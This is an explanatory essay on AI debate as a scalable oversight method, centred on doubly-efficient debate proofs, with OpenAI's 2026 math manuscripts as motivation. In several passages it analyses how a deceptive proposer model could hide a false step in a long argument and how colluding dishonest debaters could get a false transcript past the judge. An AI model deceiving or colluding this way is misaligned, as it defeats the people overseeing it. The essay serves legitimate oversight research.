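# Debate for checking long arguments: verifying an AI's proposed solution by inspecting a constant number of steps

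## A proposed solution and an argument too long to read

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. Two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the model that wins. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how people with limited time and ability can give good feedback to systems that outperform them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), adapted it to cases where a model offers a solution to a hard problem and defends it with an argument in ordinary language that is too long for anyone to read.

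One model, the proposer, offers the solution. A second model, the challenger, earns reward by pointing to a wrong step in the proposer's argument, and the judge decides between them. Whoever trains the proposer needs to know whether its argument holds, because if persuasive but wrong arguments earn reward, training makes the proposer better at producing them. Anyone who plans to act on the solution needs to know this too.

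Brown-Cohen and colleagues use drafting a law or contract as their motivating example. Whether a contract is right depends on what its words mean to people, in the worst case to a court, and single characters can matter a great deal. According to the headline of a 2014 Vox article they cite, one misplaced comma cost the US government $38.4 million. Skimming is therefore not enough, but a full expert reading yields only one training label, a verdict on one draft. If a careful reading takes ten hours, ten thousand drafts would take a hundred thousand expert hours, or about fifty years of one person's full-time work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to get feedback on the whole contract by showing a human rater a few sentences, and the same number whether the contract is ten pages long or a thousand.

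### The 722 manuscripts

The same problem arose in mathematics in October 2026. OpenAI announced a broad range of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, and put them in a GitHub repository with a procedure for revising the papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing.

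Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification.

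On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and carried over to the two that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae, following Scientific American, credits outside experts. The three manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

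Human readers have mostly looked at only parts of the release. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts near his own field, judged seven relevant, and found a Lean verification for just one of those. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Press coverage up to November mentions no complete outside reading of any of the 722 papers, so nobody can yet say how long one takes. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) puts expert review of major results in general at months or even years. Outside experts can check a single result this way. When an OpenAI model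 disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, OpenAI reported that a group of external mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. But there aren't enough mathematicians available to form 372 such groups.

A Lean proof solves only part of this problem. The batch includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. That proof has a Lean certificate, but a day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards that conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

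Two other OpenAI proofs from the same autumn, neither of them among the 722, show that a machine check may not verify the written argument. On 26 October the company announced a result on Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Fifteen days later, five outside physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined the company's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper at all. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code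 does contain a valid solution, but not the one in the paper.

In mathematics, one can sometimes accept a conclusion without reading the prose argument, because Lean has checked a formal proof. This doesn't work for a contract. Nobody can state in Lean what makes an indemnity clause acceptable to the people it will affect, so human judgement of the text is the only check available.

### Finding, checking and asking

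Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 must try one divisor after another, but checking the pair 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs for them. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The solution, together with the argument for it, is called the witness.

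Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, as in 2ⁿ, is a different animal. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, more steps than any computer will ever get through. (Which problems really need exponential time is partly a matter of conjecture. One of OpenAI's October announcements was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption on this point, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 is to verify it.)

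People can feasibly check far fewer steps than computers can. A computer can easily check a million steps, but a person spending a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus on arguments in this range, which are polynomially long and which a person with enough time could check by following a written procedure, though in practice nobody will.

Nobody can write down a person's judgement of a step as a program, so the paper treats it as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no without showing how it reached the answer. Each question put to the oracle is a query, such as whether a given study contains a clear methodological flaw. Both the models and the judge can query the oracle. A model does this by predicting, from what it learned in training, how a person would answer, while the judge has to ask a human rater. Only the judge's queries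 take up people's time, so training can cover longer arguments without more human labour, provided the number of those queries stays constant.

Two guarantees describe how reliable such a procedure is. Completeness means that the judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least *c*, whatever the challenger does. Soundness means that the judge accepts an incorrect claim with probability at most *s*, whatever the proposer does. A procedure needs both, because a judge who accepted every claim would have perfect completeness but be useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, they get *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest side always wins. Otherwise, one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, which pushes the two probabilities further apart.

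Their definition also deliberately requires the honest model to win using only polynomial time, even against a dishonest model with unlimited time. This formalizes the hope that telling the truth in a debate is easier than lying.

### The 2018 proposal

That hope comes from Irving and colleagues, whose central claim is that in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides that the model that gave the most true and useful information wins and the other loses.

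Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path through it. The two players choose that path, and each has an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. If both play well, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Whether actual models would play that well is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge.

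To see how far the idea could reach in principle, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time program. If the program checks the answer of a single model, it can settle only the questions in NP. With two models that debate optimally, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so took exponential time.

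For example, the question might be how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the challenger says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after about n rounds, the two models disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. For n = 100, this takes about a hundred rounds of subtraction and one test, whereas a direct count would involve about 10³⁰ numbers.

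The judge does very little work, but the models have to do a lot. The proposer must know the real counts to answer truthfully, and the challenger must know them to pick the right half. The best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100 and 10³⁰ for n = 200. They therefore assume the models have "arbitrary computational power", and they call the result an analogy because they don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

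Their one experiment was much more modest. Two models revealed individual pixels of a handwritten digit, competing to convince an image classifier which digit it was. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. So competition can bring out informative evidence. But the experiment provides little evidence about debates over long arguments, where any sentence may be false, because the revealed pixels were always accurate.

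The assumption of unlimited computation is important because it rules out a problem that real models could face. Their computation is limited, and this could favour the liar if a false argument takes little computation to produce but a great deal to refute.

### A constant number of steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption by giving up some of the problems in PSPACE. They consider problems whose solutions come with a polynomially long argument that a person could in principle check. The honest models then need only polynomial time, and the judge needs far less. They call a debate with this property doubly efficient.

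The PCP theorem showed in the 1990s that a long proof can be checked in only a few places. Any solution that a computer can check in polynomial time can be rewritten so that a verifier gets real evidence of its correctness from three randomly chosen bits. This would be very useful for contracts, but it requires a mathematically precise definition of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem no longer holds when the check involves questions to a black box, such as human judgement. They instead have two models compete, so that a challenger with an incentive to find the flaw does the searching and the judge looks only at the disputed step.

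The claim is that if a person could establish that a solution is right by reflecting at length on the whole argument for it, a judge with two competing models can establish it by inspecting a constant number of steps. That number may be large, but it does not grow with the length of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this under stated assumptions, which may not hold for actual models and people. The argument must split into steps that a person could check. The proposer must be able to write the argument out in full, and the challenger must be able to find the wrong step, which is hard in a text of a million steps. People must also judge the disputed step correctly. The contract fits these assumptions less well than it seems to, because a clause may be harmless by itself but disastrous in combination with another clause two hundred pages later, and a rater who sees only one of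 them will find nothing wrong.

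## What it means that a person could check the argument

Whether a person could check a contract depends on how they check it. If two clauses are disastrous only in combination, a person who approves the contract clause by clause will miss the problem, while one who compares every pair of clauses will notice it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a written checking procedure, M, and prove all their results relative to it. If M checks each clause separately, the contract will also pass a debate about M's verdict.

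### The classes NP and MA with human judgement added

M is a list of instructions that anyone can follow mechanically, except where an instruction requires judgement. At those steps, M queries the oracle O with a text of length l, which must contain everything a rater needs to answer. O also represents outside information that computation alone can't produce, such as search results or a sensor reading.

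Complexity theorists define classes such as NP for problems with a yes-or-no answer, and they call the set of problems whose answer is yes a language, L. For contracts, a problem x could be a client's list of requirements, together with the question whether any contract meets them. Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, L belongs to the class NPᴼ if there is a polynomial-time procedure M such that:

x ∈ L if and only if there is a polynomially long witness w with Mᴼ(x, w) = 1.

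The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", and Mᴼ(x, w) = 1 means that M accepts the witness when O answers its queries. This is ordinary NP, except that the checker M may ask people questions. M runs in polynomial time, so it can ask only polynomially many.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Definition 3.2 allows O to be random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each query as asking a randomly chosen person for their judgement, independently of earlier queries. M may also flip coins. The resulting class is MAᴼ, where MA stands for Merlin, a wizard who can produce any proof, and Arthur, a king with limited time to check it. M must accept with probability above 2/3 on at least one witness if x is in L, and with probability below 1/3 on every witness if x is not in L.

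| Symbol | Meaning | For a contract |
|---|---|---|
| x | the problem | the client's requirements |
| w | the witness | the draft, plus the argument that it meets them |
| M | the checking procedure | instructions for a complete legal review |
| O | the oracle | a rater's answer to one question in that review |
| l | the length of a query | how much text the rater sees at once |
| T | the number of steps M takes | the length of the full review |

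### Solution, argument and transcript

The witness for a contract contains the draft, which is the solution, and the proposer's argument for it, for example that clause 14 protects the client because it caps liability at the sum insured. The transcript is a separate record of every step when someone runs M on the problem and the witness, including each query, each answer and the final verdict. It can be far longer than the argument. A twenty-page argument might produce a transcript of twenty thousand pages if M compares every sentence with many others.

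Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the transcript as a string of T symbols, one for each step of M, with the verdict at the end. For step t, the set I(t) contains the positions that M reads to write entry t. An ordinary computing step reads only a few entries, however long the transcript is, but a step that queries the oracle may read up to l entries.

Suppose entry 812 of a review reads "the liability cap exceeds the fee". It depends on entry 40, which records the fee, and entry 655, which records the cap. Someone checking entry 812 needs those two entries and can ignore the other 809 before it. If entry 40 has the fee wrong, the error is in step 40, and entry 812 may still be a correct step because it follows from the entries M was given. A person can therefore check a single step of a huge transcript, and nothing outside I(t) can count for or against that step.

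### Does caffeine help students learn?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. In the simpler version of the example, the researcher writes the research plan:

1. Search the literature for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
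3. Combine the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that allows for the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to measure why the studies differ.

Here the plan itself is M. In the witness version, the researcher supplies only the question and asks the model to come up with a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are now the witness w, and M is just two instructions: check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan. Presumably M accepts if the plan passes the check and executing it gives the answer the proposer claimed.

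If the model proposes the same plan as the researcher, some instructions need much more human judgement than others. The literature search needs an outside database but no human judgement. People have to judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Checking the six-week requirement mostly means reading the study, though someone may have to decide whether a large end-of-term project counts as a final exam. The random effects model is arithmetic, and so is the meta-regression once someone has chosen which differences between studies to look at.

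Checking the plan, as M instructs, depends almost entirely on judgements such as whether six weeks is long enough and whether exam performance is a fair measure of learning. The researcher settled these questions in the simpler version by writing the plan, but in the witness version the proposer settles them and people have to judge whether it did so reasonably.

A six-week minimum might lead to the answer "no" and a four-week minimum to the answer "yes", even though raters would find either plan clearly correct. Under Definition 3.1, a single acceptable witness is enough to put x in L, so a proposer that wants to defend "yes" can try one plan after another and present the one that works, a problem statisticians know well. M could prevent this by requiring the analysis to come out the same under every reasonable variant of the plan. Ten independent choices of two options each would require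 1,024 analyses instead of one. With fifty such choices, running every variant is infeasible, and M would have to test a sample.

### A contract exists, but is it this one?

Theorem 7.1, the theorem for arguments with a witness, covers the case where O always gives the same answer to the same question. Its soundness condition applies when a problem x has no acceptable witness. According to the proof, M(x, w) is therefore 0 for any w a dishonest proposer offers, so the judge will reject.

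A client who orders a contract seldom doubts that an acceptable one exists, but wants to know whether this draft is acceptable. If some other draft would meet the requirements, then x is in L, and the soundness condition of Theorem 7.1 gives no guarantee about this draft, however bad it is. Similarly, suppose a proposer offers 83 and 104 as factors of 8,633. Their product is 8,632, so the witness is wrong, but the soundness condition doesn't apply because 8,633 does have factors (89 and 97).

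An earlier result in the same paper closes this gap. Theorem 5.3 has no witness in it. It covers any yes-or-no question that a procedure M can decide in polynomial time with the help of the oracle. So instead of asking whether x has an acceptable witness, take the pair (x, w) as the input and ask whether M accepts it. M decides this question by definition, simply by running. Theorem 5.3 then gives both guarantees for the pair:

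- If M(x, w) = 1, an honest proposer wins against any challenger.
- If M(x, w) = 0, an honest challenger wins against any proposer, whether or not x has some other, better witness.

The same debate is enough for this. In the protocol of Theorem 7.1, the proposer outputs w, and the two models then run the protocol of Theorem 5.3 on (x, w). This gives the user a stronger guarantee than the theorem about witnesses does. Training also needs the stronger guarantee, because it rewards a particular draft.

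Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a standard way of getting from yes-or-no questions to actual solutions, which is to build the solution piece by piece. For a contract, one would ask whether any acceptable contract begins with "This", then whether any begins with "This agreement", and so on to the end. That takes at least one debate per word, and since the last question is whether the complete text is acceptable, one might as well ask only that question.

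Even with the stronger guarantee, the user learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. M evaluates the solution together with the argument, so M(x, w) can be 0 when the solution is correct but the argument for it is flawed. For instance, the theorems in the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew may still be true, and someone may find another proof.

Part of the gap remains when the oracle is random. If x is not in L, Definition 3.2 requires M to accept every witness with probability below 1/3. If x is in L, it requires only that M accept at least one witness with probability above 2/3. Other witnesses for the same problem can have any acceptance probability, including 1/2. If M would accept a draft contract half the time, the debate will still produce a verdict, but the theorem doesn't guarantee which one.

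### What a procedure can miss

All of this shows the user that M accepts the witness, so it matters whether anyone can write an M that deserves this trust. Research on factored cognition addresses a closely related question. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that wants to use machine learning for deliberation, defines the term as breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. In its example, a person has fifteen minutes to work on a question and can delegate parts of it to a hundred copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants of their own. Two levels down, ten thousand people are working, and none has seen the whole problem. Ought wants to divide thinking this way because models need data to learn from, and the only concrete way it knows to turn thinking into data is to record people taking explicit actions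 in narrow contexts.

Ought (2020) tested this on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Other participants each saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and rated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed. With the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. With other settings, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%, not much better than guessing. Raters often disagreed widely about the same step.

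These arguments averaged about four steps, so the experiment is hardly encouraging for arguments with a million steps. It also differs from debate because no challenger picked out the weakest step and the critics could reply only in quotes. But its failures are useful because they show what gets lost when nobody sees the whole argument.

**An omitted consideration.** One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. What the reviewer was excited about, though, was the film's artistic take on history, and raters overlooked that the evidence for a political reason was missing. Ought found missing evidence of this kind behind eight of the nine false claims that it examined because they had got through. (Eight of the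 nine also involved steps that were too complex, so the causes overlap.)

M can catch omissions that someone has thought of in advance. For a contract, it could contain a list of fifty things that such contracts must settle, like what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt, and query whether each passage settles each one. A thousand-page contract with three passages to a page has 3,000 passages, so this adds 150,000 queries. That is a lot for a person, but still polynomial in the contract's length. M can't catch an omission that isn't on the list, and it can't try everything that might be missing. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and even if almost all of them are nonsense, far too many remain to try.

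The challenger could instead name the missing consideration, and M could then check whether the witness addresses it. This extension would be a different game from the one in the theorem, where M gets only x and w. The witness would have to hold up against every possible objection, and an honest challenger would have to think of the right one.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer had used those words for immature people in their twenties. The review made this clear in several ways, such as mentioning that one of them was a college graduate, but the critic couldn't find a short quote that showed it. Quotes were about 200 characters long, while the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000.

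In a contract, "affiliate" might include joint ventures on page 12 and exclude them on page 700. M can catch this by comparing every passage with every other, which takes about 4.5 million comparisons for 3,000 passages. At a minute each, a person would need about 37 years of full-time work, but the theorem requires only that a person could do it in principle. The same comparisons also catch pairs of clauses that are dangerous only in combination. Catching problems that arise only from three clauses together takes about 4.5 billion comparisons. For any fixed number of clauses, the number of comparisons is polynomial in the length of the contract, but it soon becomes impractical even for the models, which have to run M in full. M needs far fewer comparisons if the witness has to include a glossary, because each passage then has to be compared only with the definitions of the terms it uses.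 The rater sees a passage and a definition side by side.

Ought's participants also rejected many true claims, partly because some evidence is spread across a passage and can't be captured in a short quote. One review had a paragraph about the small humiliations that a film's heroine suffers, from a racist at the nursing home where she works to a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence indicates much about how good the film is, but the paragraph as a whole is positive.

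A contract can be unfair in the same way, with every clause slightly favouring the supplier though no single clause is objectionable. If unfairness adds up across clauses, M can have raters score each clause and keep a running total. This takes one query and one addition per clause, and each step depends only on the new score and the previous total. If unfairness doesn't add up this way, M can summarise the passages in pairs, then the summaries in pairs, until one summary is left for a person to judge. For 3,000 passages, that takes 2,999 merges. However, whoever approves a summary has to know what will matter later. For example, a half-sentence about notice periods may seem unnecessary to someone who hasn't read the termination clause.

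M can also show the rater more text at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the number of queries the judge makes, but they let the length of a query, l, grow with the problem, and the judge's time grows with l. In the extreme case, M could consist of a single query containing the full contract and the question of whether it is acceptable. The theorem would still hold, but the rater would have to read a thousand pages to make that one judgement. So a constant number of judgements saves human work only to the extent that the rater can judge from short extracts.

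Making M longer also has a drawback. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a single model answers a person's checks, and each added check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Ought's rule that all steps must pass has the same drawback, and even with the best settings it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

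### Reflection as a series of separate judgements

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally model long reflection as running a fixed procedure M, which sends queries to human raters, represented by O. Each answer from O depends only on the text of the query. Raters don't remember earlier questions, and in the random version a different person may answer each time. Someone who spends a year on a long argument works differently. She learns the subject as she goes, begins to distrust a definition on page 300, and returns to page 12 with a new question.

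M can handle some of this. Earlier answers are part of the transcript, so M can include them in later queries, such as whether clause 2 is still acceptable given how clause 140 uses the word "affiliate". M can also go through the whole argument repeatedly until no answer changes. Ten passes make the transcript ten times as long, which is no obstacle in theory. But two judgements that depend on each other may keep flipping, so M needs a limit on the number of passes and a rule for what to do at that limit.

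O can't represent a person who changes her mind for reasons too long to fit in a query. After three months with a new theory, a mathematician may sense that a lemma can't be right but be unable to explain why to a newcomer in a paragraph. If her answers shift as she learns, the same query gets different answers at different times, and the answers are no longer independent of each other. O is then neither the fixed function of the simple version nor the independent draws of the random one, so M(x, w) has no settled value for the two models to argue about.

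Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct, whereas in their own model a person can carry out a check wrongly. On the former view, a person who disagrees with M after a year of reflection has not found a counterexample to the theorem. She has found a reason to want a different M. (Whether raters judge single steps well is a further question, and so is what to do when the full argument is too long for even a model to write down.)

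Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial argues that if people can understand the steps a system goes through, they can supervise those steps directly, while a system trained end to end gets feedback only on its final results. A weaker argument for factored cognition is that people split up problems all the time. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) gives the example of cooking dinner, which people divide into choosing a recipe, getting the ingredients and preparing the food. But a cook who finds the shop out of cream remembers the recipe and can change it. In M, whoever does the shopping can do this only if their instruction includes the recipe.

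Critics often cite mathematicians like Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas without visible steps. This is a stronger objection to finding solutions in small steps than to checking them, since other mathematicians later proved most of his formulas with ordinary proofs. O also allows for intuition, as long as the rater can apply it to a text of length l.

The more troubling criticism is that every part of the argument has to be divisible. Assembly lines show that some work divides very well, but one part that nobody can divide without losing a crucial consideration is enough to spoil the result. This is worse for a debate, because a dishonest proposer has an incentive to find that part and put its error there. The challenger can't win by pointing to the error if every step of M's transcript is correct as it stands. The people who write M therefore have to anticipate such places, and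 the example with a witness gives them little guidance because its M has only two instructions. A rater may find each step of a plan "clearly correct" even though the plan is bad.

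## The debate in which one disputed step is inspected

Suppose that someone has written a checking procedure M that deserves trust, and that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Real raters disagree with one another, but fixed answers make the debate much easier to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol for this case with four moves:

1. The proposer outputs a witness w, such as a draft contract and the argument for it.
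2. The proposer outputs a transcript of M on x and w, with one entry for each of the T steps and the verdict "accept" at the end.
3. The challenger names one location t where the entry is supposedly wrong, and lists I(t), the entries that step t reads.
4. The judge looks up those entries and carries out step t. If the result agrees with entry t, the proposer wins. If it doesn't, the challenger wins.

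A rater is needed only if step t queries the oracle. If the step is arithmetic, a program can carry it out, so a debate requires at most one human judgement.

For example, a proposer might falsely claim that 8,633 is 83 × 104. M multiplies the two factors in three steps and then compares the product with 8,633. An honest transcript has the entries 8,300 (83 × 100), 332 (83 × 4), 8,632 (the sum) and "not equal, reject". A proposer that wants M to accept might write 333 in the second entry, so that the sum 8,633 and the verdict "equal, accept" both follow correctly. The challenger names the second entry, the judge multiplies 83 by 4, and the proposer loses. The mistake could instead be in the addition or the comparison, but any transcript that ends in "accept" for these factors must contain one.

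### A false verdict needs a false step

The soundness half of Theorem 5.3 generalises this. Suppose every entry in a transcript followed from what its step reads. The first entry depends only on the problem, the witness and M's instructions, so it would match an honest run of M. The second depends only on these and the first entry, so it would match too. The same holds for every later entry, so the last one would be M's real verdict. Therefore, if M rejects the witness but the transcript ends in "accept", at least one entry doesn't follow from what its step reads.

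An honest challenger finds such an entry by running M itself and naming the first place where its own transcript differs from the proposer's. Naming a later difference can lose the debate. In the example above, the third entry (8,633) differs from the honest one (8,632), but it is the correct sum of the two numbers before it, so a challenger that named it would lose. The first difference is always safe to name, because everything the step reads is still correct. Extra computing power doesn't help the proposer, since it can choose where to put the false step but must include one.

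Completeness is simpler to show. If M accepts the witness, an honest proposer runs M and records the computation. Every entry is then correct, so the judge accepts whichever one the challenger names.

Theorem 7.1 follows directly, since an honest proposer offers an acceptable witness if there is one, and M rejects every witness if there is none. The theorem's time limit for the honest models applies only once they have the witness, so it doesn't limit how hard the solution was to find.

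The printed protocol omits two details. First, the judge must require the transcript to end in "accept". Otherwise a dishonest proposer could win by writing a correct transcript that ends in "reject", since the challenger would find no mistake in it. Second, the judge needs to know that the challenger has listed the entries the disputed step actually reads. Suppose entry 812 compares a liability cap with the fee in entry 40. A dishonest challenger could claim that the step reads entry 41 and make a correct comparison look wrong. This can't happen if M's instructions fix in advance which entries each step reads, or if each entry has to list the ones it used.

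The proposer loses the debate if any entry in its transcript is wrong, even one that doesn't affect the verdict. If it correctly predicts 99.99% of 100,000 raters' answers, its transcript still contains about ten wrong entries, and a challenger can defeat a good contract by naming any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate what AI systems can do here, and they ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters. A mathematical proof with a small, fixable error would also lose, and the proposer would have to correct the transcript and start again.

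The protocol makes debate a zero-sum game. The proposer's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the challenger's is the probability that the judge rejects. Whichever side is right gets the full payoff by being honest, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to justify training the two models against each other. This justification is reasonable, but it establishes only that a winning honest strategy exists and is computationally feasible, and training may still fail to find it.

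*How to Avoid Debate*, which proposes checking a single model instead, objects that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Theorem 5.3 does need an honest model that can run M, but the two models don't need equal ability, because the dishonest one may have unlimited time. If both models are dishonest and cooperate, the challenger can name a correct step in a false transcript, and the judge will accept.

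### Questioning copies that cannot confer

In an ordinary debate, the judge receives every message, which in this protocol would include a transcript of T entries. Theorem 5.3 therefore relies on cross-examination, which lets the judge look up selected parts of the transcript without reading the rest. It also lets the judge and both debaters question separate copies of either model that can't see each other's answers.

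Using separate copies matters if the judge gets the entries by asking the model for them. Suppose a contract's fee, recorded in entry 40, is $2 million and its liability cap is $1.5 million, but the proposer claims in entry 812 that the cap exceeds the fee. If the judge then asks the same copy for the fee, it can reply "$1 million", and the comparison looks correct. A fresh copy that sees only a request for entry 40 has no information about which false answer would help. The copies could all follow a strategy of reporting a fee of $1 million, but then entry 40 is itself false, and the challenger names that entry instead.

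With language models, one can run several copies of the same model or remove the earlier messages from the context before asking the next question, which takes less compute. It may be simpler to save the whole transcript to a file before the challenger sees it. Otherwise, a model that answers with some randomness could produce two slightly different transcripts, each correct, and a judge who took one entry from each might find an error that neither contains.

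*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the OpenAI research from late 2019 that introduced cross-examination to debate. Cross-examination was meant to stop debaters from using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning only after hearing the objection. A separate copy of the debater has to define the term without knowing which meaning will be convenient. With debaters of unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for a more modest purpose, so that the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument.

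### Halving the computation

The protocol in Theorem 5.1 does not use cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present it as a warm-up in their conference slides, and it resembles the debate about counting primes. The proposer states what M's memory contains halfway through the computation, and the challenger chooses the half that contains a mistake. The proposer then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and they continue until the dispute is about a single step, so the proposer never shows the full transcript. A computation of 100,000 steps takes 17 rounds.

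As with the primes, a false claim about the whole forces a false claim about at least one half. An honest challenger runs M from the start and from the stated midpoint to see which half is wrong, so a mistake stays inside the disputed range until only one step is left. (The printed protocol has the halves the wrong way round. When the challenger signals a lie in the first half, the debate continues with the second. The proof makes clear what Brown-Cohen and colleagues meant.)

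Here too, the judge asks a rater at most one question, but the judge has more to read. Each message contains M's entire memory at one moment, so the judge's time grows in proportion to S log T, where S is the size of that memory. If the memory fills fifty pages, 17 rounds produce 850 pages. A program can check that these pages have the right form, but the messages become very long when a procedure has to keep a lot in memory, as it does when it compares every passage of a contract with every other. With cross-examination, the judge's time grows in proportion to l log T, where l is the length of a query, and does not depend on the size of the memory.

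With halving, nobody has to write down T entries or keep copies of a model apart. But it saves the debaters little work, since both still have to run M. In either protocol, an honest model needs time proportional to T log T, which is hardly more than running M once.

### A single mistake among 100,000 steps

A review of 100,000 steps, each requiring five minutes of human judgement, would take one person about 8,300 hours, or around four years of full-time work. In the debate, a rater spends five minutes on one step. The challenger's pointer to that step takes 17 bits, because 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 locations, while 17 can distinguish 131,072.

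| Steps in the review | Hours for a full review | Human judgements in the debate | Bits in the pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 8,333 | 1 | 17 |
| 10,000,000 | 833,333 | 1 | 24 |

For ten thousand training drafts of this size, full reviews would take 83 million hours, while one judgement per draft takes about 830 hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose still running the debate on each new problem after training, but without human feedback. The user trusts the proposer's output unless the challenger points out a flaw.

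The judge needs the challenger because checking steps at random would probably miss an isolated mistake. Suppose one of the transcript's 100,000 steps is false. If the judge has raters inspect 100 random steps, which takes more than eight hours, they have a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. To have an even chance, they would need to inspect 50,000 steps, which takes about 4,200 hours.

Random checks work against careless errors. If 3% of the steps were wrong, 100 checks would find at least one wrong step about 95% of the time. But soundness has to hold against a deceptive proposer, which needs only one false step.

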